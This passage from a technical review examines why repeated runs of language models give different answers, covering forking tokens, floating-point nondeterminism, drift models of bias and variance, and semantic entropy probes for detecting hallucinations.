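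GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26, and similar noise, 0.53 and 0.50. The persistent part was 0.11 for GLM, with a 95% interval that includes 0, and 0.28 for Gemini, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Averaging over several responses would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but leave a good deal of Gemini's. The intervals overlap, so the evidence that the two models differ is weaker than the evidence that Gemini's inconsistency persists. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent of the seven models, with average residuals of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than 2 percentage points.

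This division resembles the one between bias and variance, except that Potash compares a model's estimates with each other rather than with the truth. A model whose probabilities are perfectly consistent can still be wrong about all of them. In every model, though, larger residuals came with larger errors in the direct answer (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The noise also combines the effects of rewording and rerunning, because each new wording was also a new run.

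Potash found no sign that longer reasoning made the probabilities less consistent. The two most consistent models used only 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok 4.7, GLM and Gemini used more than 4,000, but these models differ in many other ways. A better comparison is between the three wordings of the same item, where the correlation between reasoning length and the size of the residual was between −0.08 and +0.13, and the interval included 0 for every model. This is the closest equivalent to the median split by Hägele and colleagues, and it doesn't show their effect. However, Potash used 83 cases with three wordings each, while Hägele and colleagues used thirty runs per question. The residual also measures how much a model's own estimates disagree, not how much its final answers vary. The link between reasoning length and variation may therefore be specific to tasks in which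 a run has to commit to one answer.

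## At what point do repeated runs diverge?

One question in HotpotQA, a test in which a model has to connect several facts, depends on identifying Robin Tunney as the American actress born on June 19, 1972. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) gave the question to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and had it reason step by step. At the 34th token of its response, the model named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. "Robin" was another probable token at that point, and choosing it led to completely different final answers.

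If two runs share the same text until one draws "Mia" as the next token and the other draws "Robin", their activations are identical up to that draw. After it, they continue from different facts.

A probe on the activations before the draw could not predict which name each run will get, because its input would be the same in both runs. It could at most estimate the probability of each name. The two runs differ because of the draw, but the activations may explain why both names had a substantial probability and why the choice had such a large effect on what followed.

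### Where the first difference comes from

Some runs differ before the model has written anything. In their GPQA and MMLU experiments, Hägele and colleagues changed the example questions in the prompt between groups of runs, so runs from different groups could have different probabilities for their first token.

The variance of the answers is then the average variance among runs with the same examples plus the variance between the average answers for different sets of examples. If a model always answers A with five of the ten sets and always answers B with the other five, its Brier variance is 0.5, all due to the examples. A model that splits its answers evenly between A and B with every set also has a variance of 0.5, but all due to sampling. Hägele and colleagues measured on GPQA how often an answer changed when they only resampled, and how often the majority answer changed with the examples.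 Models changed their answers on a large portion of the questions, but these counts don't show how much variance each source contributed. A researcher who wants to trace variation to sampled tokens therefore needs to keep the prompt fixed.

With a fixed prompt, runs differ mainly because of token sampling, but at many positions sampling can't produce a difference. Under the 95% cut-off that the study used for Qwen3, a token with more than 95% of the probability is the only one that can be drawn. Runs with the same text so far can therefore diverge only where the model spreads its probability over several tokens.

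Repeated runs often differ even at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the most probable token (*greedy decoding*) and the outputs should be identical. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B a thousand times at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which came up 78 times. All thousand were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

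The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits for most values, so they may have to round the result of an addition. With three digits, for example, 1230 + 23.4 becomes 1250. A sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changing order to the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the last digits of one user's activations depend on how many other people are using the server. After the lab's engineers replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order for any batch size, all thousand Feynman responses were identical. The lab disputes the common explanation that parallel calculations on a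 graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. When its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, the result never changed.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how far such differences can spread. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With numbers in BF16, a common 16-bit format, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or a little under three of the test's 30 problems. The length of its response to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both standard deviations were zero. On a larger mathematics test, over 90% of the model's responses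 diverged at some point with BF16, compared with 2.2% with FP32.

Rounding can change a greedy choice only if two tokens are almost tied. In one example, one computation gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another computation of the same step gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, reversing their order. Because the probabilities were close in both computations, ordinary sampling would have split the runs between these two words anyway. Numerical differences are therefore probably a minor source of the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured.

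Yuan and colleagues' sampling experiments are roughly consistent with this. They averaged the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME over 64 sampled runs and compared six set-ups. The standard deviation was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, so the more precise format was no more stable. On the larger test, with only four runs per problem, FP32 was more stable (0.10 points against 0.32).

Exact repetition is still useful for studying causes. If a researcher patches an activation and the response changes, rounding could be responsible unless the unpatched run is exactly repeatable. Deterministic software makes runs repeatable but is slower. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version built into SGLang, a program for running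 language models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that repeatability is guaranteed only between runs on the same kind of hardware.

### Forking tokens

The first token at which two runs differ often has no effect on the answer. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both right about Feynman. To find the tokens that do matter, one has to know what would have happened after each alternative. Bigelow and colleagues estimated this by brute force:

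1. They generated one response, the *base path*, and recorded the probabilities of the leading tokens at every position.
2. At each position, they took up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%, including the one actually chosen.
3. For each of these tokens, they kept the text before it, put the token in place and let the model finish the response 30 times.
4. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answers, which gave a distribution over answers for every token at every position.

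The distribution for a position t is the average over its possible tokens w, weighted by their probabilities:

o(t) = Σ P(w | text before t) × o(t, w)

A *forking token* is one whose choice strongly changes which final answer a run reaches. Suppose a model gives one possible next token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Of 30 continuations sampled after each token, 27 end in answer A after the first and 3 after the second. The estimated probability of A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 before the model picks a token, and either 0.9 or 0.1 afterward.

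In the actress example, the distribution of answers was fairly stable for 33 tokens, with Robin Tunney as the most likely answer, then collapsed onto Mia Sara as soon as the model wrote her name. In an MMLU physics question, it collapsed near the end, where the model wrote an acceleration of 9.8 although its previous equation came to 8.9. The digit 9 had a probability of 54%, and the digit 8 had 29%. Some forks were harder to explain. In a school mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by", although the parenthesis only introduced a remark that the solution didn't need.

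Bigelow and colleagues did this for 30 questions from each of seven tasks and looked for forks in two ways. They identified *change points*, positions where the distribution along the base path shifts abruptly, as it did at "Mia". They also estimated a *survival rate*, the chance that a run finishes without drawing any token that would drastically shift the answers away from those of the base path. Their threshold for a drastic shift is roughly a change from an even split between two answers to 92% against 8%.

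| Task | Questions with a change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (connecting facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

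On the coin-flip task, no question had a change point, but the survival rate was only 0.20. If a token with a 3% hazard of changing the answer isn't drawn, the distribution along the base path hardly moves, so there is no change point. The hazard still lowers the survival rate, though, and small hazards accumulate. With a 1% hazard at every token, the chance of surviving 100 tokens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A response can therefore have no change point even though many other runs would have left its path.

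The exact figures may be unreliable. The published survival formula is one minus the product of the hazards, which would be close to 1 for any long response. The reported rates make sense only if the calculation multiplied the chances of surviving each step, as is standard. The formula for the answer distribution also weights each sampled continuation by its probability, even though probable continuations are already sampled more often. The probabilities of long texts differ by orders of magnitude, so a few continuations could dominate a batch of 30 and make the distribution jump more than counting each continuation equally would. GPT-3.5 also wrote much shorter reasoning than current models do. The method used about a million tokens per response even then, so it would need far more for reasoning chains of tens of thousands of tokens.

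Forking tokens also show why uncertainty at the last token can be misleading. In the actress example, the model's confidence in its answer rose from about 40% at the start of the response to nearly 100% at the end, because by then the text already contained the wrong name and the answer followed from it.

### Predicting and steering the distribution

Resampling uses only a model's outputs, but its activations also carry information about which answers it might reach. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) estimated the distribution over final answers at each token by resampling, as Bigelow had done. They then trained linear probes to predict this distribution from the activation at that token, and found that activations carry information about it. This differs from predicting whether one response is right, because the distribution includes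 answers the model never gives in that run.

Zur and colleagues also tried to change the distribution by steering. They built their steering vectors as a *difference in means*, subtracting the average activations in one group of cases from the average in another. The more uncertain the model was at a token, the more easily they could steer it there. They concluded that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer.

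Part of this correlation would arise even if the network had no special uncommitted state. Suppose a steering vector always raises the log-odds of an answer by 1. An answer with a probability of 0.5 would rise to 0.73, but one with a probability of 0.99 would rise only to 0.996. To show that commitment changes the network's sensitivity, a study would have to find that the effect in log-odds also shrinks once the model has settled on an answer.

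Either way, intervening on activations after the runs diverge will probably have little effect on the answers. An experiment on error incoherence that steers only at the last token of the reasoning could therefore miss a component that matters a great deal earlier on.

### How far ahead a model plans

Bigelow and colleagues took the forks they found as a sign that GPT-3.5's final answer isn't already fixed in its activations when it starts to write. If it were, sampled tokens could change the wording but not the result. They contrast the model with a storyteller who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel". A person would correct the slip, but a language model might go on to tell a story about a hole.

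In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how early the answer can be read from a model's activations. Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a small trained network that transforms an activation and then passes it through the model's own unembedding step. They trained separate versions to predict the next few tokens, the length of the reasoning and the final answer. They tested the probes on 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to reason on these tasks.

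One task, Parity, gives the model a row of digits and asks whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times. The model counts through the row in its written reasoning. At almost every position, the probe predicted the final answer with about 50% accuracy, close to guessing. Its accuracy exceeded 90% only after the model had counted the last digit. Another task lists connections between points and asks whether a path exists between two of them. In that task, the probe could predict the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

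On easier questions, such as tests of common knowledge, early activations carried a rough signal about the answer, but the prediction became stable only near the end of the reasoning. The signal was strongest somewhat past the middle of the network. Xu and colleagues call the models' planning myopic because the activations mostly support the next reasoning step. They describe the early signal as a rough guess based on familiar patterns.

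An answer may already be determined before any probe can read it, though. A reliable model gives the same answer to a Parity question in every run, because the digits determine it. Resampling from the first token would nearly always produce that answer, but a probe at that token couldn't read it because the model hasn't done the counting yet. The study therefore shows a limit on what an early probe can read on tasks with many steps, but it doesn't show that runs stay undecided until late.

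Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that uncertainty is concentrated in a few places. They reasoned that most tokens in a chain of thought are nearly certain local steps, which dilute any measure averaged over the whole chain. When they calculated uncertainty from a small number of selected positions instead, their estimates of whether the response was right improved by up to 6 percentage points. This is consistent with the idea of forking tokens, but a position with an uncertain next token isn't necessarily a fork. Testing this would require resampling from those positions to see whether the answers change.

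### Does variance accumulate over a long run?

Hägele and colleagues suggested that variance normally accumulates along a path unless something corrects it, which could explain why error incoherence rises with reasoning length. A simple drift model shows that this isn't enough. Suppose each step adds two errors to a running total: a random one with standard deviation σ, independent of the others, and a constant one of 0.1σ that always points the same way. After n steps,

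- variance = nσ²
- bias² = (0.1nσ)² = 0.01n²σ²
- error incoherence = n / (n + 0.01n²) = 100 / (100 + n)

Variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, but bias² grows with the square of that number. The constant error therefore eventually dominates, even though it is only a tenth as large as the typical random one. Incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, falls from 0.91 after 10 steps to 0.5 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000, even though variance keeps growing.

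If a correction removes 10% of the accumulated error at each step, the total error no longer grows without limit. Bias² levels off at σ² and variance at about 5.3σ², so incoherence settles at 0.84. Incoherence still doesn't rise with length, but the correction stops it from falling toward zero. Stronger correction reduces the total error and increases the share that is variance. If each step removes half of the accumulated error, incoherence settles at about 0.97, because the latest random error hasn't been corrected yet, while the constant error has had little chance to build up.

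Incoherence does rise with length if the systematic error is present from the start and doesn't grow. Suppose every run misreads the question in the same way and so starts 10σ off, and each step then adds only random error. Bias² stays at 100σ² while variance grows with each step, as before.

| Steps | Constant error at each step | The same, with 10% correction | Fixed error at the start only |
|---|---|---|---|
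| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

All three versions accumulate random errors, and the trend depends on how the systematic errors change. To explain rising incoherence, we therefore need to know why bias grows more slowly than variance during long reasoning. Models may correct mistakes shared across runs better than random ones, or most shared mistakes, such as a wrong belief about a fact, may add to the error only once. The evidence for correction is weak. Feng and colleagues found that removing failed branches from a model's reasoning improves its accuracy, and Hägele and colleagues infer from this that models' natural error correction is currently very ineffective.

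The drift model also leaves out two features of real answers. A multiple-choice answer can't keep getting further from the truth, so its error has a limit. And the errors in a reasoning chain may not be small and independent. One forking token can produce nearly all the variance at once, with later steps adding hardly any. Resampling along a run can distinguish gradual accumulation from a fork. Accumulation would narrow the distribution over answers a little at each of many tokens, while a fork would change it in one jump. The results for GPT-3.5 contain both patterns, with small hazards at many tokens and large ones at a few.

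In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the final-layer activation moves over a response and how sharply its path bends. Correct responses tended to cover more net distance per token and change direction less than wrong ones. However, dividing by the number of tokens tends to lower the scores of long responses whether or not they are correct, and models often write more on questions they get wrong. The study also compared correct responses with wrong ones, not repeated runs of one prompt, so its results don't show whether two runs drift apart gradually or separate at one token.

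### The synthetic optimizer

The most direct evidence that Hägele and colleagues offer for a rise over steps comes from an artificial task in which they could control everything. They trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was a four-dimensional bowl,

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

with its minimum at b. The matrix A sets how steeply the bowl rises in each direction, and the steepest direction was 50 times as curved as the shallowest. The hand-coded optimizer always moved in the direction of steepest descent by a fixed distance of 0.005. From random starting points around the minimum, it produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, and Hägele and colleagues held back a tenth of them for testing.

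They wrote each position and the optimizer's next move as a string of digits and signs. The transformers, which had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the move from the position one token at a time, just as a language model predicts text. During training, the input positions were always correct. During evaluation, the program added each predicted move to the current position and gave the model the result as its next input, so errors carried over into later steps. The models did this for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias and variance measured how the resulting positions were distributed around the minimum, with distances weighted by the shape of the bowl.

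Error incoherence rose steadily over the steps for all model sizes. Small models eventually could no longer follow the correct path and got stuck, after which their incoherence levelled off at a lower value. Larger models followed the path for longer. As size increased, next-token prediction error fell smoothly, and bias in the final positions fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

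However, the variance measured in this experiment comes entirely from the different starting points, which are more like different questions than repeated attempts at one question. The models decoded greedily, so apart from rounding differences, a model that starts twice from the same point takes the same path both times, and its error incoherence over repeated runs would be 0. If a model gets stuck in a different wrong place from each start, this counts as variance, even though each failure is repeatable.

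The fixed step length may also contribute to the reported trend. An optimizer that can't shorten its steps can't settle exactly on the minimum, and will keep moving around it at a distance of up to about 0.005. Runs from different starting points would end at different places around the minimum, so the small remaining error would be mostly variance. A model that copied the optimizer perfectly would have the same error. Some of the increase in incoherence with model size could therefore come from larger models imitating the optimizer more closely.

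The task also differs from the drift model because it allows correction. The right next move leads downhill from wherever a mistake puts the language model. Incoherence can therefore rise because the runs' shared distance from the minimum shrinks, even if random error doesn't accumulate. A closer test of the accumulation claim would start many runs from the same point, sample tokens at a temperature above 0, and record bias and variance separately after each step.

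## Can activations show in advance that answers will vary?

Before the model samples its first token, its activations might contain an estimate of how much its answers will vary. If so, a probe could predict the variation without anyone running the model thirty times. A probe can't predict at that point which run will go wrong.

Training such a probe requires a measure of how much answers vary. For free-form answers, semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring the variation. Counting different strings would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers.

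### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the measure to detect *confabulations*. These are a kind of *hallucination*, a false or unfounded statement by a language model. Confabulations are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In the paper's example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

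The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Compare the answers with a second model that judges *entailment*, meaning whether one statement must be true if another is. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group. The simplest version uses the group's share of the sampled answers.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups, −Σ p ln p.

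If six of ten answers fall into one group, three into another and one into a third, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ.

Requiring entailment in both directions can separate answers that a reader would count as the same. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in two groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

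Farquhar and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers using *AUROC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer above a random correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final activation. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

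Farquhar and colleagues explicitly excluded systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data, from what semantic entropy is meant to detect. Their test still counted these as errors to detect, so the score probably understates how well the method finds confabulations. Semantic entropy measures the spread of a model's answers, like variance, rather than bias, and Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that it won't catch a model's consistent mistakes.

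The method has changed little since. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses the same grouping rule and entropy measure but a different entailment model. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate that needs 41% fewer sampled answers on average for the same performance.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single response. They took questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and the biomedical dataset BioASQ. For each question, a model wrote one answer by greedy decoding, and they saved its activations. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculated their semantic entropy. Semantic entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the training data needs no answer key.

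They labeled each entropy score high or low, using the threshold that minimizes the sum of squared distances between the scores and their group's average. If five questions score 0, 0.2, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.9, the best threshold lies between 0.3 and 1.5, where the sum is about 0.13. Moving 0.3 into the high group would raise the sum to 1.41. A question's label therefore depends on the other questions in the dataset, and a medium score could count as high for one model and low for another.

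This labelling is poorly suited to studying error incoherence. A model that is right nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.9 on the Brier version, but its answers have an entropy of only 0.33 nats. Llama-2-7B's average on TriviaQA was 1.84, so such a question would very likely be labelled low. All ten sampled answers also have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of agreeing, which gives an entropy of 0. Questions whose error is nearly all variance can therefore get the same label as questions whose answer never changes. A probe for studying incoherence would need to be trained on labels based on more runs, and to predict how much the answers vary.

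Kossen and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the response before the end marker. With short answers of about 15 characters, the probes at the end of the response distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Later layers generally gave better results. With sentence-length answers, the best layer was more often in the middle of the network, perhaps because the last layers mostly encode the next token, which in a sentence often depends more on syntax than on the answer.

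The scores were only slightly lower at the last token of the prompt, so most of the information these probes use is already present before the model writes anything. Probes at the end of the response may score slightly higher because they can detect the answer itself, for instance that the model answered "yes".

For comparison, the study also trained *accuracy probes* on the same activations, with labels for right and wrong answers instead of high and low entropy. It then tested how well both kinds of probe detected wrong answers. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, they did about equally well across models, though accuracy probes did better on most tasks for Llama-2-7B. On datasets not used in training, semantic entropy probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher in AUROC. They were still less accurate than semantic entropy calculated directly from ten sampled answers.

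Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage on new datasets. Uncertainty is a property of the model, so it may be easier to read from activations than whether an answer matches an outside key. Accuracy probes may also learn features specific to their training data, such as a subject in which the model is often wrong. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that the better probe detects uncertainty. It could rely on a shortcut that works on more datasets, such as the format of the question.

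### Newer models and longer reasoning

No published work seems to test semantic entropy probes on models that reason at length before they answer. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) used such a probe as a baseline on short factual questions. It found that adding a second probe for *verbal uncertainty*, or how doubtful an answer's wording sounds, improved hallucination detection. However, the study counted an answer as a hallucination only if its wording was confident and its semantic entropy was high, so the definition itself favored adding the second probe.

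Most later studies predict whether an answer will be right. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of internal signal in five models, including Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple linear probes on raw activations or attention patterns were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for useful results. Scores dropped clearly on other datasets, especially when the type of task also changed, for example from open questions to multiple choice. They dropped less for signals based on the output probabilities, such as the ten highest token probabilities. These results support the earlier findings that activations predict errors, at least within a dataset, and that accuracy probes transfer badly.

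How well a probe performs also depends on how the model answers. Srey and colleagues asked two of the models to answer directly, after a one-sentence explanation, or after longer reasoning. Probes were generally weakest with the one-sentence explanation, and longer reasoning partly restored their performance. These probes used activations from the response, so the results don't show how well probes could predict errors before the reasoning starts.

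Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested this by training probes on activations from the last few tokens of the prompt. One of their models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives their results on three mathematics tests, where the probe predicted whether the most common answer in five runs would be right. The non-linear probe is a small neural network. The word-count baseline uses only information about which words the question contains, and gives rare words more weight.

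| Reasoning effort | Share of questions right | Linear probe (AUROC) | Non-linear probe (AUROC) | Word counts (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe gets worse as the model reasons more, even though the model gets better. Because the non-linear probe recovers at high effort, Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the information is still present, but in a form that a linear probe can't easily read. A second experiment, on about 4,000 competition problems for school students, doesn't support this inference. The probes predicted the share of runs that would succeed. From low to high effort, the rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear probe and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the non-linear probe.

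Part of the decline may be unrelated to the activations. The word-count baseline also lost 0.10 in AUROC in the first experiment, so the remaining failures were probably harder to predict from any source. The success rates for this model also came from only five runs per question, so they could take only six values. If a model solves most problems in all five runs, those problems all get the same label, and no probe could match the ranking well.

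Still, it makes sense that an early probe would lose accuracy with long reasoning, because the model draws thousands of tokens after the probe has read the prompt, and any of them could lead to a different answer. Probes that read activations during the reasoning have more information. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports good predictions of correctness after only a few reasoning tokens. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found that activations change more in correct runs than in wrong ones, even among responses of similar length.

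A success rate also doesn't measure how much answers vary, since a model that never succeeds might repeat one wrong answer or give different ones. We therefore can't use the decline that Lugoloobi and colleagues found to predict how well a semantic entropy probe would do on the same model.

### What has the probe learned?

A high AUROC doesn't show which property of a question a probe responds to. On BioASQ, even probes on Llama-2-7B's early layers scored very high, which made Kossen and colleagues suspicious. BioASQ was their only dataset with many yes-no questions, which usually have low semantic entropy because their answers have few possible meanings. They concluded that the probes had probably just learned to recognise yes-no questions.

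Such a shortcut can score well. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are yes-no questions and half are open, and that 10% of the yes-no questions and 80% of the open ones have high entropy. A probe that detects only the type of question would have an AUROC of about 0.85 on the whole dataset, but 0.5 within either type. To control for this, researchers can report the score separately for each type, or balance the data so that the type no longer predicts the label.

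With short answers, a probe might also be detecting little more than uncertainty about the next token. Most of the variation in a one- or two-token answer comes from the first token, and the last-layer activation fully determines that token's probabilities. This uncertainty does carry information about the spread of answers, but it can be calculated from the model's output without a probe. Next-token uncertainty can't explain the results for long reasoning as easily. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* reports that a baseline combining next-token entropy with length had an AUROC of at most 0.59 after eight reasoning tokens, more than 0.21 below the probe's.

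A probe for answer spread could also do quite well by estimating how hard a question looks. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty ratings calculated from students' results. Linear probes predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Word counts alone reached 0.72 to 0.74 on the student-based ratings. Difficulty probably wouldn't fully explain how well a probe for answer spread does, because at every level of reasoning effort, the probes trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the student-based ratings did.

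A probe might instead detect whether the model is familiar with the topic. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Slobodkin and colleagues, who found signs that models encode whether a question is answerable even when they invent an answer. Unfamiliar questions would tend to produce varied guesses. But models also make errors when they know the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidates and separately tested whether they knew the fact that ruled out the wrong one and the fact that supported the right one. One Claude model at a low setting knew both facts in 61% of the cases where it chose wrongly. At most 5.5% of errors occurred when a model knew neither fact. A probe that detects missing knowledge would therefore fail to flag most of these errors, whether or not they vary between runs.

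Kossen and colleagues tested their probe on the same TriviaQA questions without and then with a passage that makes the answer easy to find. Adding the passages raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although its training data included no prompts with passages. The probe therefore can't be responding only to the topic or type of question, since those stayed the same. It could still be responding to difficulty, because the passage also makes the question easier. A long passage could also change the activations, and with them the probe's output, regardless of the passage's content. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length would test for that.

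### When several answers are acceptable

Ambiguous questions are also a problem for semantic entropy. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, discuss the question "What is a date?", which could be about a day, a fruit or a romantic meeting. A model that gives a different sensible answer each time has the highest possible semantic entropy, but so does a model that gives a different nonsensical answer each time. A model that nearly always repeats the same nonsense has low semantic entropy and looks reliable.

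They propose measuring the share of sampled answers that another model judges adequate. The first model in the example would score 1 and the other two would score 0 or close to it. In tests with OPT, an older family of models from Meta, this share predicted errors better than semantic entropy did. The tests covered reading comprehension, general knowledge and guessing the next word of a text.

The advantage also held for unambiguous questions, which suggests that allowing for ambiguity isn't the only reason for it. The judge decides whether each answer is adequate, so the measure includes an outside opinion about correctness that semantic entropy lacks. That makes the measure closer to an estimated success rate than to a measure of variation. The argument against reading variation as error doesn't depend on this comparison.

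A semantic entropy probe could also learn the number of acceptable answers to a question instead of the model's uncertainty. One could test this with open questions that the model reliably answers well but differently each time. If the probe predicts high entropy for them, it is predicting spread as intended, but that prediction doesn't indicate a likely error. Error incoherence has the same problem if an answer key recognises only one of several reasonable answers, because the others count as errors and the variation between them counts as variance.

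### Missing knowledge or an open choice?

A more useful probe would distinguish between the reasons for uncertainty. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried this for single tokens. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has practically one right continuation, so a model that is unsure of it lacks knowledge, which is called *epistemic* uncertainty. Uncertainty about what follows "Vänern is" is *aleatoric*, because many continuations are fine and no amount of knowledge would single one out.

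The true probabilities of the next word in ordinary text are unknown, so the researchers used a larger model's probabilities as a stand-in. They selected tokens at which a small model was uncertain, with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. If the larger model was nearly certain (an entropy below about 0.2 bits), they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled it aleatoric. They then tested whether a probe could predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

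A linear probe on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with the 30-billion version as the larger model, had an AUROC of 0.94 on Wikipedia articles. The study is also a good example of how to guard against shortcuts:

- The entropies of small and large models are strongly correlated, so a probe could succeed by reading the small model's own entropy. Restricting the tokens to a narrow band of entropy largely removes this option. Within the band, the best threshold on the small model's entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54.
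- Some tokens, such as a full stop, nearly always lead to an uncertain next token. Ahdritz and colleagues balanced the data so that each preceding token was equally common in both classes.
- The larger model might be certain only because it had memorised the text, so for the LLaMA models they used Wikipedia articles that were newer than the models' training data.
- A probe might rely on word patterns typical of Wikipedia. Without further training, the same probe scored 0.82 on computer code, 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings in several languages and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums.

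The results were weaker for Pythia, another model family, where a probe that scored 0.87 on Wikipedia scored only 0.67 on code. The labels also exclude tokens for which the larger model's entropy falls between the two ranges. When Ahdritz and colleagues included these tokens, accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as the larger model fell from about 85% to about 75%. The larger model also hasn't learned every fact, so uncertainty about a fact that neither model has learned counts as aleatoric, even though the fact is knowable.

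They also tried a method without a probe. They took one of the small model's likely next tokens, put the text with that token in front of the original prompt, and checked whether the model repeated the token. A model that lacks a fact should repeat it, while a model facing an open choice should be less likely to. With the same pair of LLaMA models, the AUROC was 0.71, against 0.56 for the small model's ordinary entropy. With Pythia, the method did no better than guessing. Where the method works, it suggests that the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty affects a model's behaviour, which a probe alone can't show.

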